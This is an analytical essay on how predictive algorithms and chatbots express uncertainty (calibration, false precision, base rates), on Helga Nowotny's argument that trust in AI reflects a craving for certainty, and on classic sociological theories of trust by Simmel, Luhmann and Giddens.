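# Predictive algorithms, apparent precision and the illusion of control: does trust in AI reflect a wish to remove uncertainty?

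## What a predictive algorithm says, and what people take it to say

A predictive algorithm uses past data to estimate something not yet known, usually as a probability or a score. Banks use these algorithms to estimate whether a borrower will repay, doctors whether a patient will have a heart attack, and courts whether a defendant will offend again. Welfare agencies use them to pick out claims to investigate. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do some of this work too, answering in sentences when people ask what will happen or what to do. The sociologist Helga Nowotny argues that people trust these systems because they crave certainty, and so mistake probabilities for knowledge of the future. To judge whether people read too much into a score, we first need to know how much information it contains.

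### From past cases to a score

British family doctors use the QRISK3 calculator to estimate a patient's risk of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) used the records of 7.89 million patients in England who initially had no cardiovascular disease and took no statins. They fitted one equation for women and another for men, linking characteristics such as age, smoking, blood pressure and diabetes to what later happened to these patients. They then checked the equations on 2.67 million patients from other practices. When someone enters a new patient's details, the calculator returns a figure that the QRISK website describes as "the average risk of people with the same risk factors".

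A score of 12% means that out of 100 people with the same entries, about 12 will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The calculation can't be used to identify which people those will be.

The group is also partly the modeller's choice. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. One answer is the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex, smoking habits and physical activity, but matching him on other characteristics will usually change the rate. Adding more detail does not settle which rate is Sam's risk, because the group shrinks until only Sam is left. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid also gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's record in other exams gives one risk of failing, other students' record in statistics gives another, and both are defensible. Dawid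 concludes that "individual risk" remains a deeply problematic idea, though group frequencies are still useful to people who know the pitfalls.

Accuracy across a group is enough for an insurer, but it is less satisfactory for a defendant. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned Eric Loomis, whose presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. The tool estimates risk for people with a similar history of offending and does not predict the specific likelihood that one individual will reoffend. The sentencing judge nonetheless told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community".

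### What makes a score good

Accuracy is how often an output turns out to be right. A probability such as 14% can't be simply right or wrong about one person, so researchers usually check discrimination and calibration instead. Discrimination is whether people who go on to have the event tend to get higher scores than people who don't. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the results. If a model is well calibrated, the event happens in about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability.

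A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be useless. Dawid imagines one in a place where it rains on half of all days, who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. The forecasts match the results perfectly, but viewers learn nothing about tomorrow. Good calibration also doesn't justify applying a group's rate to one person. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that people who treat a calibrated score as an individual's probability offer no argument for doing so.

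The opposite combination also occurs, with numbers that rank cases usefully but are badly wrong if taken literally. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and state a probability for each. Across the 87 problems that survived an audit, the average stated chance was 61.7%. The model solved nine, or 10.3%. Yet if one picks a solved and an unsolved problem at random, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. A mathematician deciding what to try first could use these figures. One who took "80%" to mean 80% would be badly misled: of the eight problems that the model placed between 80% and 89%, it solved three. (Keeping only problems with high self-ratings probably selects for overestimates,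 so the gap may be smaller on problems that someone else chose.)

Precision is how finely a result is stated, and false precision means stating it more exactly than the data or method can support. Gray (2024), in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, gives the example of a sleep apnoea calculator that returned "30.9%" and the label "low risk". A reader could take 31% to mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, or that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or for 31% of the time asleep. Even when read correctly, the figure has no margin of error. Gray points out that a range of 29% to 33% would suggest a stable result, while 5% to 95% would mean the user should ignore it.

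Most medical models report a single risk estimate without an interval, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025). One exception is CRASH, a tool for patients with head injuries. It gave a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Riley and colleagues also built a model of death after a heart attack using data from only 500 patients. It estimated one person's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

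When a patient is told that their risk is 30%, it is uncertain both whether they will have the predicted outcome and whether 30% is the right number. The percentage alone expresses only the first uncertainty, and an interval around it expresses the second. Some statisticians oppose showing these intervals to patients. They argue that "30%" already shows that nobody knows what will happen, and that a second layer of doubt only confuses. Riley and colleagues accept that the interval is sometimes better left out of the consultation.

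These intervals usually cover only the uncertainty that comes from which patients happened to be in the data. A model can also lack robustness, the wider property of giving the same answer when the question or the data change slightly, without anyone noticing. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the earlier QRISK2 heart model and then added information, including region and the falling rate of heart disease over the years. For women whose risk was between 9% and 10% in the original version, the fuller version gave risks mostly between 4.4% and 16.3%, on both sides of England's 10% threshold for offering statins. The two versions scored similarly on the usual population-wide measures.

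The choice of technique can have a similar effect even when the data and inputs stay the same. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five kinds of model to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six facts about each. Three of the models were equally good at distinguishing patients who had a clot from those who didn't. For one patient, these three gave probabilities of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, on both sides of the 2% threshold the researchers used for diagnosis.

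### Ten thousand people

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 people will develop a serious illness. An algorithm flags 80% of those who will develop it and 10% of those who won't.

| | Will have the event | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A person the algorithm flags has a 14% chance of the illness (160 out of 1,140). People can easily mistake this for 80%, because the algorithm "catches 80%" of those with the illness. The other 86% of flags are false alarms. Healthy people far outnumber ill people, so the 10% of healthy people who are wrongly flagged are a larger group than the 80% of ill people who are correctly flagged.

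Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The algorithm classifies 8,980 people correctly, or 89.8%, but a procedure that flagged nobody would score 98%. The flags are still informative, because a flagged person's risk is seven times the average and an unflagged person's is under half of one percent.

Now suppose the screen shows "14.04%". The arithmetic is right, since 160 divided by 1,140 is 0.1404, but the data are too few to support the last two digits. If the 1,140 flagged people are a sample from a larger population, the standard error of the rate is the square root of 0.14 × 0.86 / 1,140, or about one percentage point. Roughly two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from 12% to 16%. Justifying the second decimal place, with a margin of 0.005 points either way, would require about 185 million flagged people.

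That is only the sampling error. If the same algorithm is used in a town where 1% of people will have the illness instead of 2%, and its error rates stay the same, the share of flagged people who fall ill drops to about 7.5%, but the screen could still show 14.04%.

### Advice with no number in it

Suppose someone describes a miserable year at work to a chatbot and it replies, "you should leave the job". This is an implicit forecast, because the advice is good only if leaving is likely to turn out better than staying. That depends on the odds of finding another job, the odds of the current one improving, and how much risk the person can bear. The reply includes none of this, so the person can't tell whether it reflects a 55% or a 95% chance that leaving turns out better, or which group of similar people it draws on. The chatbot may not have estimated the odds at all, since a language model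 can give this advice without doing so.

A user can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking for a confidence level from 0 to 100 with each answer, and scored the replies by the squared gap between stated confidence and result. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%, though several of the five were reasonably accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Whether to leave a job is presumably a hard question, and it has no answer key against which anyone could check the stated confidence.

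When a chatbot gives no number, the reader can judge the reply only by how it is written. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that users can mistake stylistic polish for reliability, because chatbots put true and invented statements in the same fluent and often confident prose. A risk score at least gives the reader a percentage or a grade to question.

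### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is willingness to depend on a person or system without being able to check it fully. Reliance is acting on an output, whatever one believes about it. A caseworker who must follow a fraud score they think is worthless relies on it without trusting it. It is also possible to trust a medical chatbot but never act on its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, neither of which requires much faith in the output.

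Researchers have often drawn conclusions about reliance from measurements of trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that this doesn't work, because attitude questionnaires don't show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Only 22 of the 729 results from their search were studies that measured this behaviour with objective data, and 20 of those tested novices.

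In that literature, overreliance means accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. These definitions fit probabilities less well than answers that can be marked right or wrong. In the example above, a flagged person who takes a precaution and stays healthy has not necessarily made a mistake. Overreliance is better defined as following an output when doing so makes the decision worse, which depends on the stakes. Acting on every flag helps 160 people and burdens 980, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit to each of the 160 is more than about six times the harm to each of the 980. A cheap, safe tablet might meet that condition, but stopping someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud probably would not.

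People can also misread an output without relying on it. The judge in the Loomis case spoke of a group score as if it identified a person, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without it. This rests on the judge's own account, but if it is true, the score did not affect the sentence.

### Three claims to test

The argument that people trust AI because they want to remove uncertainty contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

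One claim is that people read outputs such as "high risk", 14.04% or a firm sentence from a chatbot as more certain than they are. Experimenters can test this by presenting the same forecast in different forms and comparing what people then believe.

Another claim is that people misread scores and rely on them because they wish to remove uncertainty. Misreading might instead come from weak teaching of probability or a screen with no room for an interval. Reliance might come from rules that protect officials who follow the score, or from experience that the tool works and saves effort. A fair test has to measure or vary the wish itself and see whether belief and reliance change with it.

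The remaining claim is that the control people gain is illusory, meaning that they believe they have more influence over an outcome than they do. The psychologist Ellen Langer studied this pattern in the 1970s. The claim could be false even if the other two are true. For example, a person who dreads not knowing might mistake a 14% risk for a certainty and take a tablet that works, gaining real control through bad reasoning. Someone else might understand the 14% perfectly and feel more in charge for knowing it, yet be unable to change the outcome.

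## Nowotny's argument that a craving for certainty lies behind trust in AI

The Austrian sociologist Helga Nowotny has spent most of her career studying how science works and affects society. She trained as a lawyer in Vienna, then earned a sociology doctorate at Columbia University, where her teachers included Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". She later became a professor at ETH Zurich and president of the European Research Council, the EU's funding agency for basic research. Before turning to AI, she wrote about how people experience time and live with uncertainty. *In AI We Trust* (Nowotny, 2021) joins the two subjects. She calls the book the outcome of a personal journey, and draws on history, other scholars' research and her own observations at conferences and in laboratories.

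### From oracle bones to risk scores

Nowotny's October 2021 essay of the same name opens with divination. Diviners in ancient China held the shoulder blades of sheep or cattle over a fire and read the future in the cracks. At Delphi, people took their questions to a priestess in a trance. Nowotny thinks the wish behind these practices is as strong as ever, and that people now turn to climate projections, foresight exercises and algorithms to satisfy it. Elena Esposito, a sociologist who studies algorithmic prediction, also compares algorithms to divination, and argues that their procedures are closely alike. Samuel (2015), in a review of Nowotny's earlier book *The Cunning of Uncertainty*, likened academics who try to see ahead to Romans staring at a cow's innards.

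People have always wanted certainty, so that wish alone can't explain why they trust a different source today than they did in the past. Nowotny argues that algorithms have acquired an unusual standing. They have outperformed people in chess, Go, protein folding and some kinds of medical diagnosis, and she accepts these results, which come from well-defined domains with clear rules. She is concerned about the use of algorithms to predict social behaviour, where many people credit them with powers far beyond human ones and believe that whatever they predict will come true. Mathematics makes the predictions seem scientifically objective, and the fact that even experts can't see inside most of the algorithms adds to the effect. This gives algorithms what she calls "a kind of superior epistemic status". People treat them as a better source of knowledge than a person, and start to feel that algorithms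 know them better than they know themselves.

Opacity doesn't obviously add to trust. A patient whose doctor refuses to explain a diagnosis may well look for another doctor. Nowotny's claim seems to depend on people already respecting mathematics, so that they assume a hidden calculation is a deep one.

Nowotny traces that respect to the eighteenth century, when governments began to use statistics to administer growing populations and sorted people by age, sex, origin, religion or criminal record, as Mager (2023) notes in *Das Dilemma mit der Zukunft*, a review of the book's German edition. A more recent example of such sorting is the algorithm that Austria's employment service used to divide jobseekers into three groups, each with a different level of support. Mager, who has studied the system, reports that it led to discrimination against women and people with health problems, among others.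 If a craving for certainty lay behind this system, it was the agency's, since the jobseekers had not asked for a score. Agencies also have other reasons to want one, and Mager mentions cutting bureaucracy and stretching scarce funds.

Nowotny argues that once people regard an algorithm as an authority, they lose sight of the uncertainty in its outputs. In her example, people given their risk of a disease begin to believe that they will get it, and "forget completely" that the algorithm only produces probabilities. In the book she compares predictive analytics to a package that people gladly accept but rarely see a need to unpack.

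Nowotny gives a different reason for the forgetting in an interview, *Helga Nowotny in Conversation with Elena Esposito* (Nowotny and Esposito, 2022). She says that evolution has not equipped people to deal well with probabilities and that doctors often don't know how to explain them, so the patient goes home "shattered and depressed". This explanation doesn't involve a craving for certainty. A patient who would much prefer an open future may still treat a 14% risk as a certainty because nobody has explained the figure. The patient's distress is also hard to reconcile with Nowotny's claim elsewhere that people find definite bad news a relief.

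She adds in the same interview that probabilities "never can tell you anything about one individual". She is right that a risk score can't show what will happen to a particular person, for the reasons Dawid gives in his examples of Sam and Karl. But taken literally, her remark would mean that a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and she counts better weather forecasts among the achievements of prediction.

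### Why a personal forecast feels different

Nowotny writes that people trust AI "as a bet on our future" while knowing that there are reasons for distrust, and that they remain deeply ambivalent about both their devices and the companies that make them. She suggests that trust and distrust can coexist because people direct them at different things. They may trust a predictive algorithm because it sends them individual messages about their own health, purchases or prospects, and they are at ease with communication between persons. They may distrust "the digital system" because it strikes them as an impersonal, outside force. She offers this explanation as a question ("Might it not be, I wondered"), not as a finding.

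A bet is an odd image for people who mistake probabilities for knowledge, since anyone who places a bet knows they may lose. Perhaps some people treat a forecast as certain while others think it is only the best guess available. Nowotny writes of "we" and doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a hard case for Nowotny's argument, as she recognises. Scientists had long warned that another pandemic would come, but governments were unprepared. People who readily follow algorithmic predictions about what they will buy, or even how they will feel, ignored a far more important prediction. She explains this by saying that predictions always depend on context, and that people who don't want to know will find reasons to do nothing. This is plausible, but it lets her theory fit any response to a forecast, because following it can be attributed to a craving for certainty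 and ignoring it to not wanting to know.

The pandemic warnings gave no date or place and concerned everyone in general, so they offered little certainty to people who wanted it about their own lives. If that is why the warnings failed, people should trust definite, personal forecasts more than vague, general ones, and an experiment could show this to be false. Nowotny doesn't state this stricter version of her theory, but it follows from what she says about certainty and about the personal appeal of algorithms.

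Nowotny argues that personal forecasts reassure people. "Such is our craving for certainty", she writes, that even when the forecast is bad "we feel relieved that we at least know what will happen". People who used forecasts only to make better decisions would welcome bad news they could act on. Relief at bad news they could do nothing about would suggest that they value certainty for its own sake. Nowotny presents relief at bad forecasts as a common experience but cites no study of it.

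Nowotny writes that the assurance predictions offer makes uncertainty easier to live with and returns to people, if only in part, "some control of the future". So she does not regard the control as wholly imaginary, despite the word "illusion" in the book's subtitle, *Power, Illusion and Control of Predictive Algorithms*. Mager sees this link between the future and control as the core of the argument. She finds it in the pandemic too, because governments put computer models at the centre of their decisions once the virus was spreading. Nowotny, however, writes that poor data made some of these models much less useful, and that no quick quantitative fix emerged that could have given policy a solid basis.

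### The paradox of prediction

Nowotny calls the resulting problem the "paradox of prediction" and describes it in more than one way. In the book's introduction, the paradox is partly that predictions concern the future but affect behaviour in the present. When people start to behave as predicted, they risk returning to a world in which the future is already fixed. A few lines later, she traces the paradox to the mismatch between an abstract equation and a human belief, which may or may not be strong enough to make someone act. In the version she has repeated since then, people use AI to increase their control over the future, but its "performativity", the power to make people act as it predicts, reduces their agency over that future.

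This is a paradox only in a loose sense, because a tool can increase control in one respect and reduce it in another. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. A bank that scores its borrowers gains some control over its losses, while an applicant it turns down loses some control over what happens next. People also don't always conform to a forecast. Many who learn that they have a high risk of heart disease change their diet or take a tablet to keep the forecast from coming true. Nowotny mentions health predictions that lead people to change how they live, but such people don't seem to regard their future as fixed.

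Nowotny's largest claim is about what would happen if a whole society got into the habit of conforming. She argues that for most of history, people believed gods or destiny had settled the future. They came to see it as open and at least partly theirs to shape only in the last few centuries, under the influence of modern science and the Enlightenment. She calls this view one of humanity's greatest social inventions.

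She credits the idea to the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, whose *Vergangene Zukunft* ("Futures Past") appeared in 1979. Koselleck distinguished the "space of experience", the past as people remember and draw on it, from the "horizon of expectation", the future as they anticipate it. In a farming village where each generation lived much as the last had, people based most of their expectations on experience. In the later eighteenth century, people in Europe began to expect a future unlike anything they had known.

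Koselleck's terms help to explain why predictive algorithms trouble Nowotny more than most other machines. An algorithm can learn only from the past because, as she tells Esposito, there is no data from the future yet. It therefore turns experience back into expectation. A society that relied on such forecasts for its loans, court sentences and policing would tend to repeat its past, including its discrimination. If people also took the forecasts to be certain, they might stop looking for alternatives. Herzfeld, in a review of *In AI We Trust*, picks out Nowotny's warning against "a closed and deterministic world" in which efficient prediction machines run things and nobody questions their effects.

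An open future may not be a better one. Nowotny's other source here is the sociologist Norbert Elias, a close friend who had lived through part of the twentieth century as a Jewish refugee. He taught that nothing guarantees progress and that societies can fall back into barbarism at any time. Nowotny fears losing the belief that things could turn out differently, for better or worse.

Nowotny's historical account is open to doubt. Her 2021 essay describes people who consulted signs to learn "which decision to take", but they would have had no decision to take if the gods had already settled everything. At least some of those who consulted oracles must have thought the future was partly open and wanted advice about it. If so, the contrast between a closed past and an open modern age is weaker than her argument requires, and a society can rely heavily on forecasts while keeping a sense of choice.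 Her book offers a modern example in Singapore, where on regular visits she found more debates, workshops and policies about the future than anywhere else. She describes a country that accepts the future as uncertain and plans carefully for it anyway.

### What Nowotny concedes

In *Bringing back friction*, Nowotny (2025) describes in detail the success of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind AI program that predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein folds. Studying a single protein used to take an entire PhD, and AlphaFold2 has in principle revealed the structures of about 200 million. Nowotny attributes this to a clearly defined problem, a team from many disciplines, unlimited computing power and a public database that thousands of scientists had filled over the years. Biologists still have to check the predictions by experiment.

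Nowotny also names weather forecasting as a success, but it fits badly with her distinction between rule-based problems and messy social ones, because the atmosphere is a standard example of the complex, non-linear systems she describes as hard to predict. Unlike storms or proteins, borrowers, patients and voters can react to forecasts about them, and this difference may matter more.

Even social behaviour is often predictable. Nowotny tells Esposito that people are creatures of habit, and that living together would be very cumbersome if they weren't. A company that exploits these regularities may therefore forecast quite well, and a customer who has seen its forecasts come true has a reason to trust them without craving certainty. She also writes in the book that people trade their personal data for convenience, efficiency and savings, and her history of government statistics is about administrators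 managing large populations. Her own work therefore contains the beginnings of both rival explanations, one about institutions and the other about what works and saves effort. She gives more weight to the craving for certainty, but a reader could accept nearly everything she reports and still doubt that the craving explains much more.

### Chatbots and friction

Nowotny wrote most of *In AI We Trust* before the pandemic, years before ChatGPT. She extended the argument to chatbots in a 2023 preface to the German edition, *Die KI sei mit euch* ("May AI be with you"). She writes that people readily attribute thoughts and intentions to things, and that generative AI exploits this tendency by using the word "I" and speaking in a personal, emotional way. This fits her suggestion that people trust whatever reaches them on a personal level. A risk score is already personal because it is about its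 reader, and a chatbot also talks with them. It may also answer without mentioning any probabilities.

In the preface, Nowotny also describes an illusion of control over technology itself, whereas in the 2021 book the illusion is mainly about the future that people use technology to predict. She writes that people are tempted to believe they have every technology under control. Industrial machines became reasonably safe only after long conflicts, and people have repeatedly discovered that they lacked control and had to improve the safeguards afterwards. Either illusion can occur without the other. An AI system might give its users accurate forecasts even if engineers fail to understand or restrain it, and people might draw false confidence about their lives from a safe, well-understood calculator. In the 2025 article she mixes the two ideas, asking whether humans still control digital technology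 and then calling it an illusion that AI will let people control their lives and the challenges they face.

That article is mainly about friction, Nowotny's word for the tension, delay and disagreement that arise when people with different interests try to decide something together. She thinks that successes like AlphaFold2 have encouraged a "technocratic dream" of solving social problems in the same way, with AI gathering all available expertise, smoothing out differences and delivering an answer without slow deliberation. She sees behind this dream an assumption that the machine knows better because it draws on more information than any person or group has. AI then becomes "the ultimate and only objective arbiter". She compares it to Leviathan, the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory to whom people hand over their power in return for peace and security.

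Nowotny's 2021 essay was about people who don't know what will happen to them and attribute superior knowledge to algorithms. In 2025 she still describes this belief, but the problem that algorithms are supposed to solve is now largely that people can't agree on what to do. A town council might know exactly how many homes a flood barrier would protect and still disagree about who should pay for it. The councillors might let an AI system decide because they are tired of an open question, but they might also be short of time or money, or expect the system to favour their side. Nowotny herself attributes the appeal to speed, efficiency and lower costs, and points to technology companies' profits. These motives fit the rival explanations better than they fit a craving for certainty.

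Nowotny identifies a danger that exists whatever people's reasons for trusting AI. Letting people appeal to human judgement is one way to guard against errors, but she argues that the more an organisation automates its decisions, the more likely it is to automate the appeals as well.

### The remedy and its critics

If people trust algorithms because they can't bear uncertainty, the natural remedy is to help them bear it. Nowotny recommended this before she wrote about AI. In *The Cunning of Uncertainty* (Nowotny, 2015), she treats promises, risk management and predictions as ways of coping with a future that will stay uncertain, and asks whether societies can learn to embrace uncertainty. Her model is scientific research, which scientists pursue because they don't know what they will find.

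In *In AI We Trust*, Nowotny says we need "wisdom". The line "future needs wisdom" ends a haiku she wrote after an AI conference, because she was dissatisfied with the one an algorithm had composed for her discussion group. Mager singles out one part of this wisdom, which Nowotny calls "cathedral thinking". Medieval builders worked on cathedrals that would long outlast them, and Nowotny wants people to think about climate change over similarly long periods.

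The phrase became the title of Nowotny's January 2026 book, *Zukunft braucht Weisheit*, which combines a memoir of her working life with essays on current questions. She writes that plans make many things easier but things usually turn out differently, and that accepting this allowed her to experience uncertainty as the openness of the future and not as a threat. She asks readers to recognise the limits of planning. She also encourages young people to become "competent rebels", who challenge existing arrangements but also learn how they work. In *Wisdom is what our future needs* (2026), a Complexity Science Hub interview about the book, she defines wisdom as being open to experience, approaching knowledge from different perspectives, and being prepared for unexpected change. The German science magazine Spektrum headlined its review with the idea that wisdom means embracing uncertainty, and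 added that Nowotny can't imagine wisdom without modesty.

Reviewers have found this ideal appealing but underdeveloped. Herzfeld calls the demand for a new ethos in AI research reasonable, even vital, but complains that Nowotny is vague about how to achieve it. She asks how AI programs could embrace ambiguity without becoming less useful, and whose cultural heritage they should draw on. She agrees with Nowotny that current attempts reduce ethics to a checklist, but finds little in the book to replace them. Mager is more favourable and praises Nowotny for placing AI in a wider history, but she ends by leaving readers to imagine whether wisdom would include radical measures against the climate crisis, global inequality and capitalist exploitation.

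Nowotny's 2025 article discusses some of the same issues as the two reviewers, though it mentions neither of them. Herzfeld had objected that the book begins with the Anthropocene, the age of human influence on the planet, but ignores AI's use of energy and water. In the article, Nowotny lists both among the harms that need a solution. She also criticises the shortage of public money for AI research and the lack of an overall framework for governing AI.

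Nowotny comes closest to explaining how ambiguity relates to usefulness with a point she takes from the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. He argues that reducing friction in computing is easy, and that the challenge is to have the right amount for a given application and context. A hospital screen, for example, could show a doctor the interval around a patient's risk before the single best estimate. This would slow the doctor down a little, but if the interval ran from 8% to 58%, it would probably make the program more useful. Nowotny's argument would be stronger if she went into this kind of detail.

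The remedy of learning to embrace uncertainty also depends on whether people trust AI because they crave certainty. It would do little for a caseworker whose managers require her to follow a fraud score, or for someone who asks a chatbot because it saves an hour of reading.

### Which steps evidence could test

Nowotny's book is interpretive, so it doesn't need to report effect sizes. She aims to connect subjects that specialists usually study separately, such as the history of statistics, the experience of time and the psychology of risk, and readers can learn a lot from the connections even if some are wrong. But several steps in her argument are claims about how people think and behave, which may be true of only some people. If a craving for certainty explains trust in algorithms, the people who crave it most should generally trust algorithms most. The table lists what would count against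 each step.

| Step in the argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People have always wished to know the future | Very little, and a constant wish can't explain why trust changes |
| They credit algorithms with objectivity and superior knowledge | They trust a forecast no more when they think an algorithm made it than when they think a human expert did |
| They forget that the outputs are probabilities | After seeing "14%", they still think the event unlikely |
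| They trust forecasts that reach them personally | "Your risk is 14%" persuades them no more than "14% of people like you" |
| They feel relief even at bad forecasts | Bad forecasts leave them feeling worse than not knowing did, or they choose not to find out |
| They adapt their behaviour to the forecast | They behave as they would have done without it, or act to prevent what it predicts |
| Society slides back towards a closed future | Belief in an open future holds up in the places that use forecasts most |

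Experiments can address most of these steps, though real decisions are harder to study than questionnaire answers. The exception is the claim that people come to see the future as closed, which would take surveys over decades and in many countries to test. Even then, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of algorithms from other reasons for feeling that the future is already settled, such as war, climate change or a long period without economic growth.

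## Why people trust systems they cannot check

Nowotny asks why people trust algorithms whose workings they can't see. More than a century earlier, sociologists began asking the broader question of how people manage to depend on money, medicine and engineering that hardly any of them could check. The best-known answers predate the spread of AI and treat such dependence as an ordinary part of modern life.

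### Between knowing and not knowing

The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, placed trust between knowledge and ignorance. He described confidence in another person as a hypothesis about how they will behave that is sure enough to act on. People need to know something about a business partner to have a basis for trusting them, but they would have no need for trust if they knew everything.

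How much a person has to know about the other party depends on the transaction. In Simmel's example, a merchant selling grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay. If the merchant wants to take the buyer on as a partner, he must also know the buyer's moral standards, how sociable he is and whether he is daring or prudent. Simmel thought that modern life was coming to resemble the grain sale. Institutions, traditions and public opinion had become so reliable that people could deal with each other knowing only a few outward facts. The drawback was that their lives rested on "a thousand presuppositions" that no individual could trace back and verify. He pointed out that even scientists mostly build on results they have not checked themselves.

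A patient whose doctor uses the QRISK3 heart calculator probably couldn't follow its equations, but knows that the doctor relies on them and finds the questions about smoking and blood pressure sensible. By Simmel's standard, that may be enough for reasonable trust.

In a footnote, Simmel also describes a faith in other people that does not come from evidence and can survive proof that they don't deserve it. He compares it to belief in God, where the proofs come after the belief, and suspects that even businesslike confidence contains a little of it. Nowotny's account of AI is closer to this footnote than to Simmel's main argument. But Simmel was writing about faith in people, and he gives no way to tell how much of anyone's confidence is faith and how much is inference.

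### Trust as a way of getting on with life

Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, explained trust as a way of dealing with the future in a 1968 book that is now the first half of *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017). The future, he argues, contains far more possibilities than can ever become real, and anyone who tried to consider them all before acting would never act. Trust lets people set most of them aside, or "prune the future so as to measure up to the present". Luhmann calls this reducing complexity.

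When a mother leaves her child at a nursery in the morning, a fire, an accident or a careless member of staff could harm the child. Trust lets her go to work as if the day will be normal, even though she has learned nothing new about it and the dangers are as likely as they were before.

Luhmann distinguishes personal trust, which grows out of familiarity and past dealings, from system trust, which is confidence that an impersonal system will work. Money is the standard example. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote from a stranger without forming an opinion of the stranger or of whoever runs the central bank. In a large society nobody can get to know enough people to rely on personal trust alone, so system trust replaces much of it. Credit scoring continues this change, because a bank that lends by score no longer needs a branch manager who knows the borrower's family.

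Luhmann and Nowotny agree that people find an entirely open future hard to live with. Nowotny argues that they cope by coming to believe the forecast will come true, whereas Luhmann thinks they only have to act as if most of the other possibilities didn't exist. The mother at the nursery gate would agree, if asked, that something could go wrong, but to an observer she behaves like someone who thinks nothing can. So a researcher who sees only that someone followed a risk score can't conclude that the person mistook it for a certainty.

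Luhmann's theory would be hard to test, because it is hard to think of an observation that would prove that trust does not reduce complexity. Christian Morgner and Michael King, who edited *Trust and Power*, acknowledge that he describes social processes in his own concepts and doesn't offer explanations that research could disprove. His work therefore doesn't refute the idea that a craving for certainty drives trust in AI, but it does undermine one argument for it, because people would have to trust things they can't check whether or not they craved certainty.

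### A bargain with modernity

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens drew on both Simmel and Luhmann. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (Giddens, 1990), he observes that he goes upstairs at home without fear, although he knows the building could in principle collapse and understands little of what its architect and builder did. He knows just as little about his car, the traffic lights and the plane he boards. He calls all of these "expert systems", meaning bodies of technical or professional knowledge that organise people's surroundings, not the computer programs of the same name. Expert systems and money together make up what he calls abstract systems.

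Giddens defines trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system. Someone who trusts a person has faith in that person's honesty or love, while someone who trusts a system has faith in principles they do not understand. He writes that "all trust is in a certain sense blind trust", because people who had mastered the relevant facts could draw a conclusion from them instead of trusting.

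Giddens gives several reasons why most people trust abstract systems most of the time. Schools teach science from first principles that seem beyond doubt, and few pupils stay long enough to reach the controversies, so they leave with a general respect for technical knowledge. The systems usually work, and regulators monitor many of them. People often have no real alternative. A person who dislikes fluoride can drink bottled water, but it would be extreme to refuse piped water altogether. Giddens says people make a "bargain with modernity", with a mixture of deference, scepticism, comfort and fear that varies from person to person.

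Nowotny was puzzled that people both trust and distrust AI, and suggested that they trust and distrust different things. Giddens would expect this mix of attitudes. He thinks all trust is ambivalent, because people need it only where they are ignorant, and ignorance is always a reason to be cautious.

Luhmann came to reserve the word "trust" for cases where people know they are taking a risk. In his example, a used-car buyer knows the car may be a dud and will partly blame themselves if it is. Someone out for a Sunday walk who never thinks about cars leaving the road has only "confidence", and would blame others for an accident. Giddens objects that trust is usually a continuous state and seldom a conscious choice. The distinction is still useful for AI. A man who asks a chatbot about a rash could have called a doctor instead, so he is taking a risk of his own. If a fraud algorithm screens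 a woman's benefit claim without her knowledge, she is not trusting it in either writer's sense.

Giddens thinks trust meets an emotional need. He uses the term "ontological security" for people's sense that they will go on being who they are and that the world around them is dependable. Following the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, he traces it to infancy, when a baby learns that a parent who goes away will come back. Adults maintain this security largely through routine, and when their routines collapse, they are overwhelmed by anxiety.

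This differs from Nowotny's craving for certainty in what it implies about forecasts. Routine gives people security because it lets them stop thinking about what might happen, and a forecast makes them think about it. A woman who has never worried about her heart is unlikely to feel more secure when a calculator puts her risk at 14%. If Giddens is right, people whose lives feel stable should often prefer not to know. Demand for personal forecasts should come mostly from people whose routines have already broken down, perhaps because of a diagnosis or a lost job. Giddens did not predict this himself, and his evidence for his psychological claims is thin. He cites experiments by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which people ignored small conventions of conversation and left others hurt and suspicious. The experiments show that people depend on routine, but not that an adult's trust in aircraft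 goes back to a baby's trust in its mother.

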